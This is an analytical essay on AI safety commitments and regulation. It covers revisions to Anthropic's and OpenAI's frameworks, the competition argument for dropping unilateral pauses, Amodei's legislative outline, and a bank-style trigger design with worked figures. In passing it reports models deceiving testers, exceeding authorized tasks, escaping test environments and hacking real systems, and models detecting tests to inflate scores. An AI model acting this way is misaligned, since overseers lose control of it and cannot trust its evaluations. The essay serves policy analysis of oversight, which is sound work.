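The third case concerns research ability, for which the 2025 policy had two thresholds. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to argue in writing that it had reduced the risk from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more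 subjective assessments than the company would like. Two weeks later, the third version of the policy removed the threshold. This probably saved Anthropic little work, because it had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

The higher research threshold was much more burdensome. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could let a model reach it only with, at minimum, security that would stop theft by state-level attackers. The third version made that level of security a recommendation, and this was the most important obligation that the rewrite removed. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its current research threshold because of models it expected to build. The old and new definitions differ, but both count forecasts as well as observations. The current one is probably harder to meet because it uses a faster baseline. Under the 2025 text, Anthropic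 would therefore probably have had to secure those models against states before training them, or use the exception for rivals.

Other changes made the policy stricter. From October 2024, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, instead of waiting for a test to show that the model had crossed it. In 2026, the trust gained the power to request outside reviews of risk reports.

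Some changes are hard to classify. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step. It then extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. The company argued that the short deadline had led to rushed tests. This is plausible, but the company was also relaxing a deadline it had missed.

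The timing alone does not show that Anthropic changed its thresholds for convenience, because people learn most about a threshold when a model gets close to it, so honest corrections would also come then. But the revisions of March and May 2025 and February 2026 all reduced what the company had to do, and none required outside approval.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Other developers have similar exceptions. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lower requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind considers rivals' models when deciding how much protection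 a release needs.

OpenAI's last condition limits the damage from a race to the bottom but does not prevent one. Suppose three developers have safeguards that stop 99, 99 and 60 percent of attempts at misuse. If the first two need only do better than the third, they could drop to 61 percent. The requirement that overall risk not rise meaningfully protects better, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement.

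*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August 2026 and that the new monitoring of Astra added about 20 percent to computing costs. Developers want these clauses because a rival that skipped such monitoring would save a good deal of money.

### How good is the competition argument?

Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In its current policy, Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened, but it gave up the promise because it considers the situation likely enough to prepare for.

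Whether one company's pause would help depends on the danger. Suppose three developers offer equally capable models, and one has no effective safeguards against misuse. A group that wants to build a weapon will use that model, so a pause by either of the others achieves little. But suppose the danger is that a developer's own models cause a catastrophe, with an independent chance of 1 percent a year at each company. A pause by one company then cuts the total risk from about 3 percent to about 2 percent, even if the others continue.

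The argument is therefore strongest for misuse of abilities that a rival already offers. It is weaker for automated research inside a company, and it hardly applies when a developer has a clear lead, a case in which Anthropic still promises to delay.

Anthropic could reply that its presence makes the other companies safer. If its absence raised the risk at each of the other two from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, pausing would not reduce the overall risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says this influence works through recruits, who tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Those companies then take more interest in the practices. GovAI counts 11 companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did, which is some evidence of influence.

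But Amodei also acknowledges that a company that isn't in the lead can still influence others in this way, though less strongly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes up this point and argues that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race toward more powerful AI. If a company in second place can still spread good practices, a pause reduces safety less than Anthropic suggests.

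Competition is a good reason for a developer not to promise an unlimited unilateral pause, but a much weaker reason not to promise a short one. At the pace METR reported in November, the length of task that AI models can complete grows by about 30 percent in six weeks and tenfold in a year. A developer that stopped for a year might well become irrelevant, but one that stopped for six weeks could probably recover.

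Anthropic's other reason is that companies are tempted not to admit crossing a threshold when doing so would place heavy demands on them. This is the gaming problem again, and the events of November are consistent with it, because Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold when meeting it no longer required the company to stop anything. Companies may be more honest about thresholds that demand nothing of them, but such thresholds also constrain them less.

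Williams and Freund initially disliked the change. They argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act, whereas a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release will not get the same reaction. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return. And they thought that if the problem is a lack of coordination, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

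They came to view the update more positively after studying it more closely, mainly because they valued the roadmap and the risk reports. They had also already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They thought the company would more realistically have used its exception and argued, perhaps wrongly, that its own model added little risk, and that it was better for the company to admit it will not pause alone. This is a reasonable defense of the update, but it also implies that the original promise would probably have failed when it was needed.

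### Safeguards and delays that did follow

Companies have nevertheless added safeguards and accepted delays. Three cases show how much their written thresholds had to do with it.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training build weapons, though it had not established that the model could. It applied stronger filters against misuse and stronger protection against theft, which it described as a precaution. But its policy required these safeguards for any model it could not show to be safely below the threshold, so the written rule did cause them. Anthropic had published its plans for the safeguards seven months earlier. This is good evidence for Karnofsky's claim that thresholds help developers prepare, although Anthropic had narrowed the security standard the week before the release.

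The second case is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported on September 28, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had judged that Astra met its Critical threshold for hacking, which required stronger safeguards. That may have made the company less willing to tolerate such behavior, but the reported reason for shelving GPT-6.1 was the behavior itself, not a capability threshold. The decision seems to have depended mostly on OpenAI's judgment of the test results.

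When a company relies on judgment, it matters who makes the decisions. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this, saying the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Anthropic's delays of November 2026 were also judgment calls. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." It had also limited its staff's use of one model while it improved its monitoring. Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to the release, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for Anthropic's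 next model. Parekh's account fits better with Amodei's statement, because Amodei made the release depend on better filters and gave no date.

Anthropic had met its research threshold three weeks earlier, but doing so did not require a delay. Its written policy commits it to keeping misuse filters at least as strong as its early ones, so the higher standard Amodei applied in November was not in the policy. Anthropic itself decided to delay, and it will also decide whether to extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

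Both companies gave something up by delaying, and they did more than their published policies required. But other developers could not have predicted the delays from those policies, and had no assurance that the same finding would lead to a delay next time. This matters for the competition argument because a rival is more likely to hold back if it can count on others to do the same.

### Would thresholds written in 2020 have stopped AI already?

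Some advocates of a pause think developers should be held to commitments they never made. They argue that if people had listed in 2020 the signs that should halt AI development, they would have included models that deceive people or pretend to share their developers' aims. Models have since done both in tests. On this view, developers should therefore stop until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards.

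This helps counter the tendency to get used to each new danger. One objection is that early thresholds were often badly chosen, and Anthropic's record includes an example. In 2023, Anthropic required stronger protections for any model that succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. A year later, it concluded that abilities at this level did not justify those protections and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further tests.

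By 2025, the checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. On METR's trend, the best public models could do eight-hour tasks roughly six months before November 2026, when Anthropic met its research threshold. METR's tasks differ from Anthropic's, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the checkpoint would have been a fairly good early warning, though a poor reason to stop.

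Commitments that companies published are a fairer test than 2020 thresholds written today, because anyone writing those thresholds now knows which ones models have crossed. In 2023, Anthropic guessed that the danger level after next would include models that had become the main source of national security risk in an area such as cyberattacks, or whose weights would greatly speed up a malicious AI program. Astra's hacking ability and Anthropic's research speedup are at least close to those descriptions. Anthropic had labeled the guesses speculative and expected to change them, but a reader who took the 2023 policy at face value would have expected a pause by now unless much stronger safeguards were ready.

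The reply is also weaker for dangerous behavior than for test scores. Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta escaped from test environments, and some hacked into real systems. A threshold based on such behavior is hard to dismiss as too low. The proposal's main weakness is its condition for restarting, because safety researchers might never agree, and companies and governments are very likely to override a rule that has no practical way to end.

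### Amodei's plan for binding rules

If developers cannot restrain themselves alone, the obvious answer is a law that restrains them all. Anthropic asked in June 2026 for governments to have the power to block risky models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. In his November essay, Amodei outlined legislation with five elements:

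1. mandatory risk assessments;
2. outside testing and audits;
3. independent evaluators who work inside the companies;
4. a "speed limit" on the use of AI to build better AI;
5. government power to slow the most advanced development.

For the fifth element, Amodei would accept either limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research or a ban on training and releasing new models until matching safeguards exist. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers the ban because it rewards companies for developing better safeguards. A federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause is needed. Unlike the company policies, this if-then commitment would have an outside decision-maker. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

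Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a voluntary version that lasts only 14 days. Parekh notes the difference, and the competition argument predicts it, since Anthropic would accept a wait four to six times as long if its rivals had to wait too. The slowdown would depend on how much the new model contributes to building the next one. If a company builds a much stronger model every four months and needs each one to start on the next, a 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle to six months. But researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait, so the slowdown would be smaller.

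Amodei also cites the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he says advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. His proposed law would go further and require the practice.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (an industry shaping regulation to serve its own interests), according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge has some basis. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators and a waiting period, so the law would cost it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. Large companies can also spread the cost of audits over more revenue.

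But the plan includes terms that a company seeking protection would normally avoid. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance with a federal law to shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, strongly agrees with both positions. The waiting period would also apply first to whichever company built a much stronger model, and Anthropic is one of the most likely to do so. How much of Sacks's charge is right depends on the details, especially whether small developers are exempt and who defines "much stronger".

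Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. However, OpenAI has made a related proposal that developers prove their safeguards are adequate at each of a series of thresholds, starting with how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI also argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, and says it hurt its own competitive position by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models. It has not yet said where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass.

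Congress may be more receptive next year. Democrats take control of both houses in January (Parekh 2026, *AI*), and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority. A bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

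## Designing an AI trigger from the banking evidence

Amodei's outline and OpenAI's proposal leave open where the thresholds should be and how a company would show that it is below them. Bank regulators have had to answer similar questions about capital, and *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts their answers to AI. Mehta's proposal applies to the AI systems that developers use in their own research and operations. These are often stronger than released models, and laws that apply at release do not cover them.

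### A clearinghouse and three measures

The first part of Mehta's system is a government clearinghouse for reports of dangerous capabilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches, and flaws in how training has shaped a model's aims. Companies' own test teams, hired testers, independent researchers and government evaluators would send in the reports. The clearinghouse would sort them by severity and pass each one to a standing group of experts, who would already have a plan for the first steps, such as cutting the model off from the network.

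A clearinghouse could notice things that no single company can. If the same method of getting around restrictions works on two companies' models in the same month, the companies probably share a weakness, perhaps because they use the same software or training data. Bank regulators also look for these common exposures, but Mehta acknowledges that regulators needed decades of reporting to measure them.

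The second part turns a model's risk into required safeguards, much as risk weights turn a bank's loans into required capital. One of its three measures, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's training compute. A is how freely the model can act, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry so far. R is how many users and other systems the model can affect, where 1 is the most widely deployed model.

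Mehta gives the example of a hypothetical Model X, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and used by about 400 researchers inside a company. With A at 0.70 and R at 0.15, its ECAR is 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has only partly disclosed which tools the model can use, so A could be as high as 0.85 and R as high as 0.25. The rule uses these higher values, so disclosing less can bring a company under tighter rules. Here, they raise the ECAR to 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts Model X in the strictest tier, starting at 5 × 10²⁵.

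Cumulative Red-Team Hours, the second measure, counts the time testers have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Each hour counts for more if the tester is independent and has deep access to the model:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| A hired outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
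| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X needs more testing.

The Alignment Robustness Score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows its rules and uses its tools with restraint, including on long tasks and when testers try to make it fail. Mehta gives no formula for it. Model X scores 0.62, below the 0.75 that the strictest tier requires. The company would therefore have to isolate the model from most of the network, stop it from writing code into other systems until an independent audit, give it no new users or tools, and submit it to more independent tests.

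Nobody has tried this on a real model. Mehta ran no experiments and describes the weights and cut-offs as illustrative figures for a pilot to calibrate. One problem already visible is measuring autonomy relative to the industry's leader. If a rival builds a system twice as autonomous, Model X's score could fall from 0.70 to 0.35 although the model is as dangerous as before. If every developer's models become twice as autonomous, no score changes. A macroprudential measure should catch that industry-wide growth, so a fixed baseline, like those in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies, would work better.

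A developer can easily raise its score on the testing measure. Model X is 412 weighted hours short, and its developer could close the gap with about 1,370 more hours from its own staff, or roughly nine people working for a month. Mehta would discount hours that repeat earlier tests, which helps, but somebody has to judge what counts as repetition. The robustness score, like the results of other behavioral tests, will be too high if the model detects that it is being tested.

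### Which bank rules carry over

Mehta bases the system on six mechanisms from bank regulation:

| Bank regulation | Proposed AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Capital requirements based on risk weights | Safeguards based on the three measures |
| Stricter rules for systemically important banks | Stricter rules for "systemically important AI institutions" |
| Countercyclical buffer | Controls that tighten when capabilities surge and relax when progress slows |
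| Public disclosure of risks | Published compute use, safety results and incident counts |
| Living wills, which are plans for winding up a failed bank | Plans for shutting down or retiring a dangerous model |
| Technical staff at central banks | A government unit with machine learning experts |

The countercyclical part has the weakest support. Its trigger, the Capability Surge Index, mainly follows how quickly ECAR is rising across the largest developers. Officials would have to respond to the index publicly but could choose the response. Under the same approach, known as guided discretion, 18 of 33 countries never raised the bank buffer above zero.

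Relaxing controls when progress slows also makes less sense for AI than for banks. Regulators release a bank buffer because losses have arrived and the capital can absorb them. A model that can help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous in a year without progress. Mehta's argument for relaxing is partly political, since rules that visibly loosen in calm periods are more likely to survive a change of government. That may be true, but it supports dropping unnecessary controls whatever the pace of progress.

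The proposal is stronger on gaming. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank that calculates its own risk weights must report risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give. If its own models produce $60 billion and the standard weights produce $100 billion, it must use $72.5 billion. Mehta would similarly have developers disclose their own ECAR figure next to one calculated from standard tables, so that auditors could see the difference.

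### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, draw a different lesson from finance. They argue that AI is more like finance than like drugs, so the law should cover large developers rather than particular models. American law can approve drugs one at a time because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Financial products change quickly, and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so the law largely regulates the firm. The paper's sample wording applies to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to do so this year.

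Critics of model-based triggers object mainly to compute thresholds. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, could beat many larger models at coding and math but almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Legislators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or learning that continues after release. A company's spending is easier to establish than a model's training compute. Some dangers also do not come from any single model. A spy might steal an important algorithm, or a company might combine a skilled agent with a weaker model that knows dangerous biology.

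Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn against making dangerous capabilities the trigger for regulation, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them. This is a serious objection to any if-then rule, but it is much weaker when safeguards apply until tests rule out the danger.

Companies could try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting their research among subsidiaries. Banking law already deals with this by treating firms under common control as one. Such splitting would also be easy to spot, because only five to ten American companies are near the frontier. A bigger worry is that small companies may one day build dangerous models cheaply, and Ball and Ramakrishnan concede they have no very good answer to that.

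A spending threshold can determine which companies to watch, but not when a model needs stronger protection. Koessler and colleagues use compute as a first filter. Spending could take over that role and determine which companies the law covers, while a model's capabilities determine its safeguards. California and New York include a revenue test in their laws, but such a test can miss a company that spends billions on research before it sells anything. Counting planned spending also avoids the delay that let Silicon Valley Bank outgrow its rules.

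### How AI developers differ from banks

Capital protects a bank against almost any kind of loss, and the bank can add it a little at a time. An AI safeguard usually works against one danger. A filter that blocks questions about viruses won't stop someone from stealing the model, or stop the model from sabotaging its developer's code. The safeguard may also not exist yet. Protection against state-backed thieves, for example, could take years to build however much a company spends. An AI trigger therefore has to activate earlier than a bank trigger. But a developer can always give a model to fewer people, take away its tools or hold back its release, while customers keep using an older model. Closing a bank disrupts its borrowers and depositors at once, which is one reason regulators hesitate to do it.

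The BIS economists could test their thresholds against dozens of crises, but there has been no AI catastrophe to test against. Developers can, however, run a model thousands of times with its safeguards on and off, while regulators can't rerun an economy under a different capital rule. Researchers can also run randomized trials. In METR's single-task pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Similar trials could show how much a model helps people with many kinds of work, but not how often criminals would succeed with it.

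Bank supervisors can demand records and impose penalties, whereas AI developers mostly judge themselves, which makes AI rules easier to ignore. But the United States has thousands of banks and there are only a few AI developers, so a government could afford permanent inspectors at every developer.

AI also changes faster. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons, the length of task a model can complete, were doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace they grow by 78 percent in a quarter, so officials who meet four times a year would always be working from old figures. It helps that developers decide when to train and release a stronger model, whereas banks cannot decide when a recession starts.

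AI also has no equivalent of a central bank, which can lend to keep the financial system going when bank buffers fail. Nobody can retrieve a stolen model. Mehta acknowledges that, without the conditions that make bank rules work, ratios and tiers might look rigorous but give false assurance.

### Where to put the warning line

Suppose legislators decide that a model needs strong safeguards once it succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 100 hours. The 100-hour figure is illustrative, because nobody has shown that danger starts there. Suppose also that developers test every 3 months and need 6 months to prepare the safeguards.

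In the worst case, a model crosses the warning line the day after a test. The developer finds out three months later and then needs six more months to prepare, so the line has to give nine months' warning. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow in that time by a factor of

2^(9/3.6) = 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7

The warning line must therefore be 100 ÷ 5.7, or about 18 hours. Public models have already reached up to 27 hours. On this trend, they passed the line about two months before reaching 27 hours and would reach 100 hours in just under seven months. A developer that started today would have less than a month to spare, and none if its internal models are ahead of public ones by more than that margin.

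The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Changed assumption | Growth to allow for | Warning line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7-fold | 18 hours |
| Tests every month | 3.8-fold | 26 hours |
| Test results arrive a month late | 6.9-fold | 15 hours |
| Safeguards take 3 months | 3.2-fold | 31 hours |
| Safeguards take 12 months | 18-fold | 6 hours |
| Safeguards are ready in advance | 1.8-fold | 56 hours |
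| Time horizons double every 6 months | 2.8-fold | 35 hours |
| Time horizons double every 1.8 months | 32-fold | 3 hours |

Preparing safeguards early gains more time than testing more often. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity may delay measurements for some time after a model's release, or leave some models unmeasured. If faster AI research halved the doubling time, the line would be at 3 hours, which models passed in 2025.

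The line also moves in proportion to the threshold. A threshold of 200 hours would put it at 35, which public models have not yet reached. Whether the alarm should already have gone off therefore depends on the threshold, which nobody has established.

The doubling time is fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, which would put the line between 15 and 21 hours. But the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a model measured at 18 hours can really do 41-hour tasks, it will reach 100 hours in less than five months instead of nine. This matters if legislators chose 100 hours because of what people can do in that time. If they chose it as a score on the same tests,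 the error cancels out because it affects the line and the threshold equally.

The calculation also assumes that each doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that this is not true for short tasks. A 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one, so models' time horizons rose from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling, as the calculation assumes, but few tasks are long enough to test this near 100 hours.

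A single measurement may be too imprecise to show whether a model has crossed the warning line. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test set had only 19 tasks longer than 8 hours. The estimate is below the warning line, but the interval extends far above it.

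### Protection by default, in steps

Because the intervals are so wide, the rule has to specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. Protection should apply unless the developer shows that it is unnecessary. OpenAI's early monitoring of Astra and the standing bank buffer both support this choice.

One way to apply this default is to use the top of the confidence interval, as Mehta does with Model X. Opus 4.6 would then have counted as a 66-hour model, above the warning line but below the threshold. Developers that want fewer duties would have good reason to test more, because more evidence narrows the interval.

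The drawback is more false alarms. Suppose protecting a model costs $5 million a month, and leaving a dangerous one unprotected does $500 million of harm a month on average. Protection is worth its cost whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 percent. But if the chance is barely above 1 percent, about 99 of every 100 protected models would have been harmless without protection, and their developers will justifiably complain.

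Graded steps keep the cost down, as they do with the bank buffer. The steps for this example might be:

| Time horizon, top of the interval | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| 18 hours | Start preparing safeguards and test every month |
| 35 hours | Monitor all use with tools and limit which staff can reach the model's weights |
| 70 hours | Add no users or tools until outsiders have reviewed the safeguards |
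| 100 hours | Use the model only for safety work until all safeguards are in place |

As with the Basel payout limits, small steps also give a developer less reason to dispute each crossing. But steps do little if they are skipped, as happened when some failing American banks dropped straight to the lowest capital category. A much stronger new model could also skip steps, so it should have to meet the requirements of every step up to its own level before staff can use it widely. This would keep some models out of wide use for months.

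### Using several indicators

Time horizons alone are too narrow a basis for steps this costly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At the current doubling time, a factor of 33 would move an alarm by 18 months. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, although two have the highest scores on its capabilities index.

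The better indicator depends on the danger, so a rule that covers both the replacement of researchers and hacking needs two kinds of test. Real work is the better guide to whether AI can replace researchers, because everyday research is messy. For hacking, tasks with checkable results are better, since a break-in either succeeds or fails.

It also needs a way to combine them. Suppose there are three independent indicators, each of which gives a false alarm for 10 percent of harmless models and misses 30 percent of dangerous ones:

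| An alarm requires | False alarms | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|
| One particular indicator | 10% | 30% |
| Any one of the three | 27% | 3% |
| At least two of the three | 3% | 22% |

Any one indicator should be enough to trigger the less burdensome steps at 18 and 35 hours. At 70 and 100 hours, one indicator could trigger the step provisionally, and the developer could lift it by showing that the other two are clearly below the line. The indicators would share some flaws. For example, if a model can tell when it is being tested, several indicators could be too low at once, so the combination would miss dangerous models more often than the table suggests. Three sets of tests also cost more to run and keep up to date than one.

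### Who tests and who decides

Developers who know when outside tests will take place can prepare for them, as banks do when they shrink their balance sheets at the end of a quarter. Testers could instead arrive in randomly chosen weeks and examine whatever models the staff are using. A company that uses an unassessed model for nine weeks would then have a 47 percent chance of avoiding every visit if there were four a year, but only 10 percent if there were twelve. The Gujarat trial supports random checks as part of a wider package. Surprise visits would interrupt work and let more people see company secrets. Testers would also need a steady supply of new tasks, because models may come to recognize old ones.

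Someone outside the company, with more authority than METR had at Anthropic, should then decide whether the model has crossed a line. METR noted that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. A public body could see all the evidence and act on it without publishing it. It should probably be small, since strong committees with two agencies were much more likely to use the bank buffer than those with five. Companies could pay for it through a common fund, as long as none of them chooses its own examiner.

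An outside body can fail too. India's central bank eased its restrictions on weak state banks while the government that owned them was pressing it to do so. Mehta also warns that officials might use safety reports to spy on companies, demand secret access to their models or punish companies that fall out of favor. Limits on how officials may use the reports, and a right to challenge decisions in court, would reduce this risk, although court cases take time. The proposal suggests giving the work to two US agencies, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither agency can require such reports, so Congress would have to give them that power.

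The outside body also needs a deadline. Supervisors knew of serious problems at Silicon Valley Bank for more than a year without completing an enforcement action. Requiring the body to explain inaction is not enough, because officials who leave the bank buffer at zero can always publish a reason. The rule could give the body 30 days to impose the next step or publish its reasons for not doing so. If the body did neither, the step would take effect automatically. Any decision not to act should expire at the next monthly test. US regulators have 90 days to close a critically undercapitalized bank, but AI time horizons would grow by 77 percent in that time, compared with 21 percent in 30 days.

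A deadline this short will sometimes force a decision on weak evidence. The deadline also adds a delay, so the warning line in the example would have to drop from 18 hours to 15.

### Changing and relaxing the rule

Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released the first model that had to meet it. A binding rule should require notice before anyone loosens it. The two years Kydland and Prescott suggested would be too long, because time horizons would grow about a hundredfold over that period. Six months' notice would limit the growth to about threefold and still prevent most last-minute changes.

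Tightening should take effect immediately, so that developers cannot rush to release models before it applies, while loosening should follow a notice period. The bank buffer is instead raised with notice and cut immediately, because banks need time to raise capital and relief is urgent in a recession. If a new AI requirement calls for a safeguard that does not exist yet, the developer would have to restrict access until it does. The main drawback of slow loosening is that mistakes last longer. Anthropic decided in 2024 that its threshold for models that can copy themselves was too low, and a notice period would have kept that threshold in force for another six months.

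Relief from safeguards for a single model should depend on evidence about that model. The rule might require either two outside assessments, three months apart, that both put the top of the model's interval below the threshold, or a failed attempt by outside testers to beat a cheaper safeguard. The first option would make a developer wait at least three months even if the first assessment was right. A rival's carelessness should not be enough to justify relief, although current policies often take it into account.

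Emergencies are harder to handle. If attackers already have an equally capable model, hospitals and power companies may need the restricted one to find their own weaknesses before the attackers do. The outside body could let named organizations use it for 90 days at a time. The time limit matters, as it probably did for the leverage relief that ended on schedule in 2021.

Mehta also proposes that the law expire regularly unless legislators renew it, so that officials who abuse their powers cannot keep them by default. But a divided Congress could then end every safeguard by doing nothing. A safer design would let only the officials' powers to collect and use company data expire, and would keep the safeguards in force until Congress votes to remove them. Without new data, officials would have trouble enforcing the safeguards, but developers would still have a legal duty to maintain them.
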